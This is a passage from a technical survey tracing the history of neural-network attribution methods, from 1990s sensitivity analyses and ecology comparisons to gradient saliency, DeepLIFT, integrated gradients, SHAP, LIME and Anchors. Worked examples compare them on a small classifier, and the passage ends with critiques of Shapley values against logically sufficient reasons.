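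Mørch and colleagues therefore made two approximations. They skipped the retraining, arguing that neighbouring voxels carry similar information, so removing one should hardly change the best weights. They then estimated the rise in error with a Taylor expansion, as the pruning method Optimal Brain Damage does for removing a weight.

In their set-up, removing a voxel amounts to fixing it at its average over the scans. For one scan, let x be the voxel's difference from that average, g the derivative of the output with respect to the voxel, and e the correct value minus the network's output. If E is half the sum of the squared errors, then

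saliency ≈ sum over scans of [e·x·g + ½(x·g)²]

Suppose for one scan e = 0.2, x = 0.5 and g = 0.1. Removing the voxel lowers the output by about 0.05, which increases e to 0.25. Half the squared error rises by 0.01125, from 0.02 to 0.03125. The first-order term, e·x·g, accounts for 0.01 of this rise and the second-order term for the other 0.00125.

Maps of three brain slices made from the first-order term alone looked almost identical to maps that included the second-order term and to maps of the full change in error. Mørch and colleagues also reduced one slice to nine resolutions and found that the approximation improved as the number of voxels grew, and that the first-order term was enough for very large inputs. But the full calculation also left out retraining, so the tests support the Taylor approximation but not the argument for skipping retraining.

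Skipping retraining may even be an advantage for explanation, because the saliency then describes how much the existing network relies on the voxel. A retrained network would use neighbouring voxels in place of the missing one, so an entire region could look unimportant because no single voxel in it was essential. A more serious weakness is that the first-order term contains the error e. If a network fits every scan perfectly, this term is zero for every voxel, even if the output depends heavily on some of them.

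The most salient voxels for eye movements included a large cluster in the visual cortex. Other statistical analyses of the same data had found a matching pattern. A second network, which distinguished finger movements from rest, gave a map centred on the primary sensory-motor cortex. These locations are plausible, but a map of the brain regions most related to the task would highlight them whether or not a network used them. Since 2013, "saliency map" has more often meant an image of a network's gradients.

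### Which score ranks inputs correctly?

By the early 2000s, ecologists had many methods but little evidence about which to trust. Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek tested seven of them in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), using a network that predicted the density of brown trout nests from habitat features. They judged partial derivatives the most useful because they gave the most complete results, and ranked the profile method second. The perturb method and Garson's weights ranked the inputs well but lacked stability. Classical stepwise methods, which add or remove one input at a time and record the change in error, gave the poorest results.

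Nobody knew how much each habitat feature mattered to the trout, so this study couldn't show which ranking was right. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) made this criticism in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* and repeated the comparison on simulated data, where they had set the relationships themselves. They also tested connection weights, and measured how closely each method's ranking matched the true one. Connection weights averaged 0.92, and the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's method did worst, although it was the most common choice in the ecological literature.

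This is strong evidence against Garson's method, but weaker evidence for connection weights. The result applies to other data only if the relationships resemble the simulated ones. If each input steadily raises or steadily lowers the outcome, its positive and negative paths offset each other and adding them with their signs is the right calculation, so simulated data of that kind would favour connection weights. A test with U-shaped effects, or with inputs whose effect depends on context as in Baxt's network, could favour a different method. In the example above with biases of −2, connection weights rank the more influential input last.

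The true ranking of the variables in the data can also differ from their true ranking in the network. If a network has learned to rely on an irrelevant input, a good explanation should give that input a high score, but the score would count as a mistake in this comparison. This matters less when the networks are more accurate.

The later paper *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applies the connection weights method to networks with several layers by multiplying the weights across layers, but notes that no importance method is considered a gold standard.

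### Retraining can change the scores

Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data can end up with different weights. De Oña and Garrido measured how much this affects importance scores. Their data came from 858 bus passengers in Granada, who rated the service overall and on 12 aspects, such as speed and cleanliness. They trained 50 networks for each of 30 designs and chose the design with the lowest average error, which had six hidden units. Its 50 networks differed only in their random starting weights.

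Most of the trained networks had an average error below 5%, but the importance scores varied enormously between networks. With connection weights, and especially with partial derivatives, any aspect could score anywhere from 0% to 100%. The profile and perturb methods were somewhat steadier, with the frequency of buses always scoring above 70% and 55%, respectively.

Averaging each score over the 50 networks brought the rankings much closer together. These are the averages for six of the 12 aspects, relative to the most important one:

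| Aspect | Profile | Perturb | Connection weights | Partial derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Speed | 78% | 64% | 76% | 73% |
| Information | 64% | 43% | 67% | 71% |
| Proximity | 60% | 23% | 55% | 58% |
| Accessibility | 17% | 8% | 15% | 37% |
| Cleanliness | 3% | 7% | 27% | 44% |

All four methods rank frequency, speed and information highest, in that order. The percentages are less reliable. For example, cleanliness is almost irrelevant according to the profile method but nearly half as important as frequency according to partial derivatives. De Oña and Garrido consider any of the four methods valid for a ranking. They recommend the partial derivatives method least because its results varied the most, although Gevrey and colleagues had preferred it.

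These results also count against a claim by Pizarroso and colleagues that the derivatives will be the same regardless of training conditions if a network predicts accurately enough. If two inputs are always equal in the data, a network that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₂ make identical predictions, but the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 in the first network and 0 and 1 in the second. Real inputs are rarely identical, but passengers who are happy with a bus's speed may well be happy with its frequency too, which leaves some freedom in how a network divides the influence between them.

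Networks with similar accuracy may use their inputs differently, in which case a faithful score should change from one network to the next. The variation in scores therefore doesn't prove that they are wrong. Averaging over 50 networks makes sense for a bus company that wants to know what its passengers value. But the average may not describe any one of those networks, so it can't replace a score for the network that made a particular decision.

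## How do later attribution methods build on the early scores?

Later attribution methods mostly use ideas already present in the early scores: derivatives, products of weights and activations, and the effect of removing an input. From about 2009, researchers applied these ideas to individual decisions and then to much larger networks. They also added an explicit baseline (the reference input against which a contribution is measured) and a guarantee about what the scores add up to, both of which the early scores mostly lacked.

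### Gradients return

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, explained a decision by the gradient of the class probability at that input. Their main test used a Gaussian process, which isn't a neural network, to predict from counts of 142 molecular substructures whether chemical compounds cause mutations.

The researchers computed a gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds and ranked the substructures by their average gradient. Nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138. The individual gradients also showed an exception hidden by the averages, which was that substructures called epoxides raised the predicted risk for most compounds but not for steroids. Toxicologists already knew that steroids are immune to this effect.

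In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used derivative-based sensitivity analysis on a deep convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. They had trained the network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, taking the largest value across the colour channels. One backward pass through the network produces the whole map.

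The derivative is the same quantity that Zurada and Engelbrecht used in the 1990s, computed through more layers. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects, although the network had been trained without object locations. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner. The maps clearly carried some information about location, but they used the absolute value of the derivative, so they didn't show whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

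Gradients can also fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs. Baehrens and colleagues suggested averaging the gradients over a small region around the input. SmoothGrad (2017) does much the same by averaging the saliency maps for noisy copies of an image. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives 50 copies as the usual recommendation.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A derivative shows what would change the output, which can differ from what produced it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a formula for the capital that two investments will produce in ten years:

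C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

Suppose someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return far more in the second. But the first investment produced $105,000 of the final $115,000. Both rankings are correct, because the derivative measures sensitivity, while the product of derivative and amount measures contribution.

Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" attributions, although both describe a single case. A refused loan applicant might use the sensitivities to decide what to change, or the contributions to understand the refusal.

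### Saturation

In a network, a derivative can be almost zero even when the input has had a large effect. To see this, multiply the weights and bias of the four-input classifier by 5 and apply a sigmoid:

output = sigmoid(10a + 10b + 10c − 10d − 15)

Every input keeps its class, because the weighted sum stays on the same side of zero. For a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0, the weighted sum is 5 and the output is 0.993. The derivative of the output with respect to a is 10 × 0.993 × 0.007, or about 0.07, but setting a to 0 lowers the weighted sum to −5 and the output to 0.007.

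This effect, called saturation, occurs because the sigmoid is nearly flat at a weighted sum of 5. The derivative there doesn't reflect the steep part of the curve that the sum crosses when a changes. The derivative for a was 0.39 in the original classifier, so a seems to matter less here only because the network is more certain.

The output of a ReLU network can be flat over some range of inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though x is the only input.

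Removing one input at a time avoids this problem for a = 1 and b = 1. But Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the problem remains when inputs can substitute for each other. If a, b and c are all on, the weighted sum is 15. Switching off any one of them reduces the sum to 5, so the output falls by only 0.007. Switching off all three lowers the output almost to 0.

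### Multiplying the gradient by the input

The simplest way to turn a sensitivity into a contribution is to multiply it by the input:

gradient × input = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is a first-order Taylor estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function. For other functions its accuracy is not guaranteed, and it still fails under saturation. In the saturated classifier, a and b score 0.07 each, which leaves most of the output of 0.993 unexplained.

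Layer-wise relevance propagation takes a different route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected that the derivative at a point has no direct relationship to the value of the function there. Their method starts with the output itself and divides it among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the inputs. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it sent forward:

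Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × hᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ hₖwₖⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the higher layer, hᵢ is the value of unit i in the lower layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. The method guarantees conservation, meaning that the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the relevances of the inputs add up to the output. Bach and colleagues warn that conservation isn't enough by itself, and describe a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input relevance of the same sign as the output, even if some inputs count against the class.

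In ReLU networks, a common version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient × input. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, and the output is twice that unit's value. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the hidden value is 4 and the output is 8. Relevance propagation assigns all 8 to the hidden unit, then splits it in proportion to each term's contribution to the hidden value. x₁ contributes 3 of the 4, so it gets ¾ × 8 = 6, while x₂ gets 4 and the bias gets −2. The derivatives of the output with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 4, so gradient × input also gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4.

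Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, proved the general result. The value of each hidden unit appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels and leaves only the weights along active paths, which make up the gradient. The result requires four conditions:

- The hidden units are ReLUs. (Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, is also allowed.)
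- The denominators include the biases.
- The small constant ε, which implementations add to avoid dividing by a number near zero, is negligible.
- Propagation starts from the final weighted sum, before any sigmoid or similar function.

If the denominator in the example left out the bias, x₁ and x₂ would get scores of 4.8 and 3.2 instead of 6 and 4. These scores add up to the output without any share for the bias, but they no longer equal gradient × input.

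Sigmoids also break the equivalence. If propagation starts from the saturated classifier's output of 0.993, then a and b get 1.99 each and the bias gets −2.98. These contributions sum to the output, but a contribution of 1.99 is hard to interpret when the output can't exceed 1. Ancona and colleagues likewise found that this version of relevance propagation gave no meaningful results in networks with sigmoid units.

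### Measuring the difference from a reference

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in the same 2016 paper, explains the difference between the output and the output for a reference input. It runs both inputs through the network and records the value of every unit each time. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function f with the average slope between the two runs:

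multiplier = [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

Here z and z⁰ are the unit's weighted sums for the actual input and the reference. The method combines these multipliers with the weights as backpropagation combines derivatives. It then multiplies the result for each input by that input's difference from the reference. The resulting contributions add up to the difference in output, a property that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

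For the saturated classifier with an all-zero reference, the weighted sum rises from −15 to 5 and the output rises from almost 0 to 0.993. The multiplier is 0.993/20, or about 0.05. Multiplying it by the weight of 10 gives a and b contributions of about 0.5 each.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, instead averages the actual gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

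IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

With an all-zero baseline, a and b both equal t along the line, and the weighted sum is 20t − 15. The derivative for a is close to zero at first, peaks at 2.5 when t = 0.75, and falls back to 0.07 at t = 1. Its average over the whole line is

10 × [sigmoid(5) − sigmoid(−15)] / 20 ≈ 0.497

So a and b get about 0.5 each, and c and d get 0 because they don't differ from the baseline.

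In practice, a program adds up the gradients at points along the line. Four equally spaced points would give a and b 0.66 each here, and twenty would give 0.498. The exact scores must add up to the change in output, a property called completeness, so the user can detect that four points are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of that change.

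Sundararajan, Taly and Yan derived integrated gradients from axioms. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same scores. Integrated gradients satisfies it because derivatives depend only on the function. DeepLIFT and relevance propagation don't, since their scores depend on how the network divides the calculation among its units. This dependence is a fault if the aim is to explain the function, but less clearly a fault if the aim is to describe how a particular network computes it.

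Many paths between the baseline and the input would satisfy completeness, but Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. They also used the scores to find a design flaw in a network that predicted the activity of molecules, after noticing that several atoms had identical attributions despite having different neighbours.

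### Averaging over subsets

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperate. In an attribution, the features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the others are missing, for example because they have been reset to a baseline. With M features, the score for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

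The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. An equivalent procedure switches the features from missing to present one at a time, records how much the output changes when i is switched, and averages that change over all possible orders.

In the saturated classifier, switching a on before b raises the output from almost 0 to 0.007, and switching a on after b raises it from 0.007 to 0.993. The average of the two changes is again about 0.5.

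Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula. They treat an attribution as a small linear surrogate, which starts from a base value and adds one score for each feature that is present. They list three desirable properties:

- The scores and the base value add up to the output.
- Missing features score zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every context, the feature's score doesn't fall.

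Once the meaning of "missing" is fixed, only Shapley values have all three properties.

The exact formula needs the output for all 2ᴹ sets of features, about a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, one of several approximations in the paper, fits the linear surrogate to a sample of these sets. Like LIME, a 2016 method, it fits a surrogate to altered versions of one input, but it replaces LIME's hand-chosen weights with weights that recover the Shapley values. With four features, sets of one or three features get a weight of 0.25 and sets of two get 0.125. The surrogate must match the output exactly for the empty and full sets.

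The table compares scores for the saturated classifier, with all inputs off as the baseline:

| Method | Score for a, with a and b on | Total of all scores | Score for a, with a, b and c on | Total of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.07 | 0.13 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Removing one input | 0.99 | 1.97 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
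| Shapley values | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The last three methods give the same scores here because the active inputs are interchangeable and the scores must add up to the change in output. Their scores can differ when inputs play different roles. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller input at every point on the straight line between the baseline and the input. Shapley values attribute half to each input, since the output stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective, and I agree.

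*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) raises a stronger objection to gradient-based methods, arguing that they generally can't accurately capture how inputs work against each other. For example, let the output be ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. The weighted sum is −0.5 everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, so the gradient is always zero and both inputs score 0. But x₁ alone would have raised the output to 0.5, and x₂ prevented this. The Shapley values show this conflict, with 0.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂.

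One score per feature cannot always predict the effects of removing features both individually and together. When a and b are on in the saturated classifier, removing either lowers the output by 0.987, and removing both lowers it by 0.993. Scores that match the two individual effects therefore add up to 1.974, about twice the joint effect. Ancona and colleagues proved that the gradient-based methods they studied, and the removal of single inputs, predict the effect of removing every set of features only if the model behaves linearly.

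### Choosing a baseline

Two people can apply the same method to the same decision and get different scores because they chose different baselines. The original four-input classifier shows this clearly because its score is linear, so DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and Shapley values all multiply each weight by the input's difference from the baseline. For a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0, where the score is 1, they give:

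| Baseline | Score at baseline | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs off | −3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only d on | −5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All inputs on | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Average of all sixteen inputs | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Every row correctly accounts for the difference between the case and its baseline. The first row gives d no credit for being off, just as weight × activation did. Likewise, if the baseline for an image is all black, every black pixel scores 0, even if the network recognised the object by its dark outline.

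Gradient × input also has a baseline, since it measures every input from zero. The score for a temperature therefore depends on the scale. The derivative is the same in Celsius and kelvin, because a change of one degree is the same in both, but 20 °C is 293 K, so the score is almost 15 times as large in kelvin.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. The baseline should contain no signal because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions could then reflect the alteration. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest using whatever the user wants to measure differences against as the baseline. For DNA, one of their choices was to shuffle each sequence several times and average the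 results.

SHAP uses a distribution of inputs as its baseline, so its scores depend on how it treats related features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, each is on half the time, and a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. If both are on in the input being explained, the output is 0.5 above average, and SHAP divides that difference between the two features.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the expected output given the known features. Knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so each input scores 0.25 under this definition. Their practical approximations usually treat features as independent, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. The second result describes the network correctly, but computing it requires inputs with x₁ on and x₂ off, which never occur in the data. TREPAN also queried the network on inputs that don't occur in the data.

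### Which links are historical?

Many early scores are special cases or close relatives of later ones:

| Early score | Later counterpart | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivatives | Gradient saliency | The same derivative, for one input |
| Saito and Nakano's relation factors | Occlusion and Shapley values | The effect of one input in one context, or averaged over the data |
| Sanger's contributions | Relevance propagation | Weight × activation, for a single layer |
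| The 1995 saliency map | Gradient × input | Both use a Taylor estimate of removing an input |

Saito and Nakano's isolated effect, which switches one symptom on while all the others are off, is one of the terms in the Shapley formula. Their average effect weights every case in the data equally. If the data contained each combination of four inputs once, each of the eight settings of the other three inputs would have a weight of 1/8. For a case with all four inputs on, the Shapley weights would be 1/4 for the setting with none of the other three on, 1/4 for the setting with all three on, and 1/12 for each of the six in between.

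Relevance propagation uses Sanger's product of weight and activation as its numerator. In a network with one layer of weights, starting relevance propagation from the weighted sum gives exactly these products if the denominator includes the bias.

The main term in the saliency measure of Mørch and colleagues is gradient × input, with the average scan as the baseline. This term is weighted by the network's error and summed over all scans.

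These relationships are mathematical, and citations support only some of the historical links. Simonyan and colleagues credit a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues, who compare their gradients to sensitivity analysis but take their examples from statistics and expert systems. Bach and colleagues do acknowledge the older work on neural networks, citing surveys from ecology that cover derivatives, perturbations and weights.

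In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus also used the older term "sensitivity analysis" for occlusion, in which they covered parts of an image to see how the classification changed.

SHAP comes from another line of work. Its precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), presents its method as an extension of one by Štrumbelj and colleagues, who had already used Shapley values to explain predictions. Integrated gradients draws on economics, where the same formula, known as Aumann–Shapley, is used to divide a project's cost among its participants.

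The papers by Baehrens, Simonyan, Sundararajan, Ancona and their colleagues, and the 2016 DeepLIFT paper, don't cite Saito and Nakano, Sanger, or Mørch and colleagues. The earlier ideas may have spread in other ways, but these papers contain no evidence that the later methods came from them. Even the name "saliency map" seems to have been adopted for gradient images without reference to the brain scans of 1995.

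## How do rules and attributions differ, and how have they been combined?

The four-input classifier gives the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 0 a score of 2a + 2b + 2c − 2d − 3 = 1, so its class is positive. Four methods explain this decision as follows:

| Explanation | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, against uniformly random inputs | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
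| Sufficient reason | a = 1 | b = 1 | (free) | d = 0 |

All four rows are correct, although gradient × input gives d a score of zero and the sufficient reason must include d. Gradient × input uses zero as the baseline for every feature, so d scores zero because it is off. The sufficient reason must guarantee the class for every input that meets its conditions. Without the condition on d, it would also cover a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, d = 1, which scores −1.

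The gradient for c is as large as the gradient for a, but the rule leaves c out because switching it on can only move the score further from the class boundary.

A rule gives a guarantee over a region, while an attribution divides up the difference between an output and a baseline. (The gradient does neither, since it has no baseline.) A change to the score can affect one without the other. For example, changing the constant from −3 to −1 moves the class boundary, so any two of the conditions a = 1, b = 1 and d = 0 are now enough to guarantee the class. But every number in the first three rows stays the same, because adding a constant changes neither the slopes nor the differences. Multiplying the whole score by 5 leaves the rule unchanged but makes the numbers five times as large.

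### Does a score explain a particular classification?

The gradient row supports Corbett-Clark's view that sensitivity analysis gives insight but doesn't explain particular classifications. The classifier assigns five of the sixteen inputs to the positive class and eleven to the negative. The gradient is (2, 2, 2, −2) for all of them, so it can't be the reason an input is assigned to either class.

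Contribution methods do better. The Shapley values are specific to the case, and they add up to 2, the difference between the case's score of 1 and the average score of −1. They therefore explain why this case scored higher than average, but they don't show whether changing the inputs would change the class. In a linear model, a user who also knows the score can work this out. Switching a, b or d lowers the score by 2, twice that input's Shapley value. This is more than the margin of 1, so all three must stay fixed to keep the class. The calculation fails when hidden units make the effect of one input depend on the others.

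Corbett-Clark's claim therefore holds for derivatives but not for every kind of score. In his thesis, he himself plots how much each variable contributes to each of his prototype rules. In the earlier loan example, the rule determines whether the applicant's total distance from the prototype is within the limit, and the contributions show that income accounts for most of that distance.

### Using scores to make rules shorter

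Other researchers of the 1990s used influence scores to reduce the work of rule extraction. In 1994 Tickle, Orlowski and Diederich proposed DEDEC, which *Neural methods of knowledge extraction* summarises in three steps:

1. Rank the inputs by importance, using the network's input weights.
2. Select clusters of cases, using the important inputs.
3. Learn rules from those inputs alone, with an ordinary rule-learning program.

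Keeping only the five highest-ranked of twenty yes/no inputs cuts the number of possible "and" rules from almost 3.5 billion to 243. Corbett-Clark reports that DEDEC produced very simple and accurate rules for three kinds of network, but notes that both test datasets had been generated from rules. The method also depends on an accurate ranking. A score based on connection weights was zero for an input with a strong U-shaped effect, and a ranking with the same error would remove an input that the rules need.

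Viktor, Engelbrecht and Cloete (1995), in *Reduction of symbolic rules from artificial neural networks using sensitivity analysis*, used sensitivities to identify irrelevant inputs and deleted the conditions on those inputs from the extracted rules. This left fewer and shorter rules, and dropping the inputs also gave the extraction algorithm fewer combinations to search. They report that the reduced rules compared favourably with those of conventional rule learners.

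Whether such a deletion is safe depends on what "irrelevant" means. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three ways a function can be insensitive to a feature. The feature may have no effect anywhere, it may have no effect in a small region around one input, or the function's derivative with respect to it may merely be zero at that input. For smooth functions, each property implies the next, but none implies the one before it.

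A condition can be safely deleted from a rule if its feature has no effect anywhere. A small derivative is much weaker evidence that deletion is safe. In the saturated version of the four-input classifier, the derivative for a was only 0.07, but switching a off changed the class. A large derivative doesn't mean that a condition is necessary. The rule "if a and b and c and not d, then positive" remains true without c, although the derivative for c is as large as the one for a. Sensitivities are therefore best used to suggest deletions, and a verifier can check whether the shortened rule still holds.

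### LIME and Anchors

In *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) treat rule extraction and attribution as separate classes of method. They state that rules for one input, or for its neighbourhood, are more faithful than rules for all possible inputs, which is plausible because a simple model has less to imitate in a small region. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin built two well-known methods on this idea, one that produces scores and one that produces rules.

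LIME, from 2016, fits a local surrogate:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by changing some of its features.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a small linear model to the outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies more. Its coefficients are the scores.

The fit makes the following sum as small as possible, apart from a penalty for complexity:

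Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here f is the model, g is the linear surrogate, D is the distance between the original input x and a copy z, and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. LIME is a pedagogical method under the 1995 taxonomy because it learns from queries, but its output is an attribution.

If each variable in LIME's surrogate for the four-input classifier indicates whether a feature keeps its original value, fitting the surrogate to the score without a penalty gives the coefficients (2, 2, −2, 2). These are twice the Shapley values, because each coefficient compares the score when a feature keeps its value with the score when the value is switched, while the Shapley value compares the first score with the average of the two.

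The size of the neighbourhood matters once LIME explains the class, coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. If all sixteen inputs have equal weight, the scores are (0.375, 0.375, −0.375, 0.375), and the surrogate predicts 0.69 for a case where the classifier outputs 1. As σ shrinks, copies with a single change dominate, and the scores approach (1, 1, 0, 1), which is nonzero for exactly the inputs in the sufficient reason. This match doesn't always hold. Suppose a class is positive when x is on or when y and z are both on. If all three are on, no single change alters the class, so every score approaches zero.

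Anchors (2018) searches for a rule that applies to the input and meets a precision target set by the user, such as 95%. Precision is how often altered inputs that meet the rule's conditions keep the original class. The algorithm adds conditions step by step, samples altered inputs until there is enough statistical confidence that a candidate rule meets the target, and gives priority to rules with high coverage.

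If every input combination is equally likely, the rule "a = 1 and b = 1" has a precision of 75%, since it fails in one of the four settings of c and d. It covers a quarter of all inputs. Adding d = 0 raises the precision to 100% and halves the coverage. With a precision target of 95%, Anchors would need all three conditions, the same three as the sufficient reason.

But suppose d is on in only 4% of inputs. The two-condition rule now fails only when c is off and d is on, which happens 2% of the time. Its precision is 98%, so Anchors can leave d out. The short rule is a good summary of what usually happens, but it doesn't guarantee the classifier's output in the rare case where d is on. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make this distinction in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, warning that Anchors rules may be unsound, unlike rules that come from sufficient reasons.

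### Do Shapley values rank the wrong features?

Marques-Silva and Huang made a more serious criticism of Shapley values. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. They showed that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two yes/no features:

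| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The case to explain has both features on, so the output is 1. Feature 1 alone guarantees this output, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is irrelevant. Shapley values are computed from the output averaged over the unknown features. This average is 0.75 if neither feature is known, 1 if only feature 1 is known, 1.25 if only feature 2 is known, and 1 if both are known.

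Feature 1 determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 because revealing it first raises the average by 0.25 and revealing it second lowers the average by 0.25. Feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0.25 because revealing it first raises the average by 0.5 and revealing it second changes nothing.

To find out how common such results are, Marques-Silva and Huang examined all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four inputs. In 61.7% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. Across all functions, this happened in 105,184 of 1,048,544 cases, or about 10%, and an irrelevant feature had the highest score in fewer than 0.2% of cases. These percentages are not estimates for trained classifiers, which are not random functions.

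In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva answered the objection that their examples were too artificial by saying that the number of counterexamples was already vast. Létoffé and colleagues have since added examples of the same problem in continuous models. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists misleading importance scores among the known limitations of Shapley-based methods.

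The 2024 version of *Explainability is Not a Game* gives another example, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. It always predicts 1 for honours students. One honours student studies science and comes from an urban household. Her honours status gets a Shapley value of 0, while her household gets 0.08 and her subject gets −0.5. If the predictions for arts students without honours fall from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, the Shapley value of her honours status rises to 0.28, making it the most important feature, although her own prediction is unchanged. Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason for this shift inscrutable.

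The baseline explains this, however. Before the change, the average prediction over all possible students was 1.42, so her prediction of 1 was below average. Afterwards the average was 0.92, so her prediction was above it. An attribution that divides up the difference from the average has to change when the average does. That difference might help someone comparing her with other students, but not someone who wants to know what guarantees her prediction.

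The main reply to this criticism is that logical relevance and Shapley values measure different things. Raskutti and colleagues argue that no single definition of importance is correct, and that people should compare only methods that address the same notion of relevance. In the two-feature example, feature 2 changes the model's output whenever feature 1 is off, and is irrelevant only once feature 1 is known to be on. *MinShap* (2026), which concerns statistical feature selection, similarly distinguishes a feature's average contribution from whether it matters in every context.

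Choosing another standard version of Shapley values doesn't remove the conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes scores based on setting a feature to a value from scores based on observing that value, and notes that the two agree when features are independent. The features in the counterexamples are independent, so both versions give the same misleading ranking. The counterexamples also don't break the rule that a player with no influence gets nothing, because that rule applies to features that never change the average, and feature 2 does change it. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes more generally that the axioms of game theory needn't match what users expect of a model's features.

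The counterexamples refute some of the claims researchers had made for Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko claimed that the contributions reflect any effect the features might have on the output. Feature 1 has a large effect and a score of zero, so that claim is false. A user who reads a zero as "this feature didn't matter" will sometimes be wrong. Marques-Silva and Huang also conclude that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed", but this follows only if the scores are supposed to measure logical relevance. The scores still divide up the difference between an output and the average output, as their definition requires.

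### Computing scores from sufficient reasons

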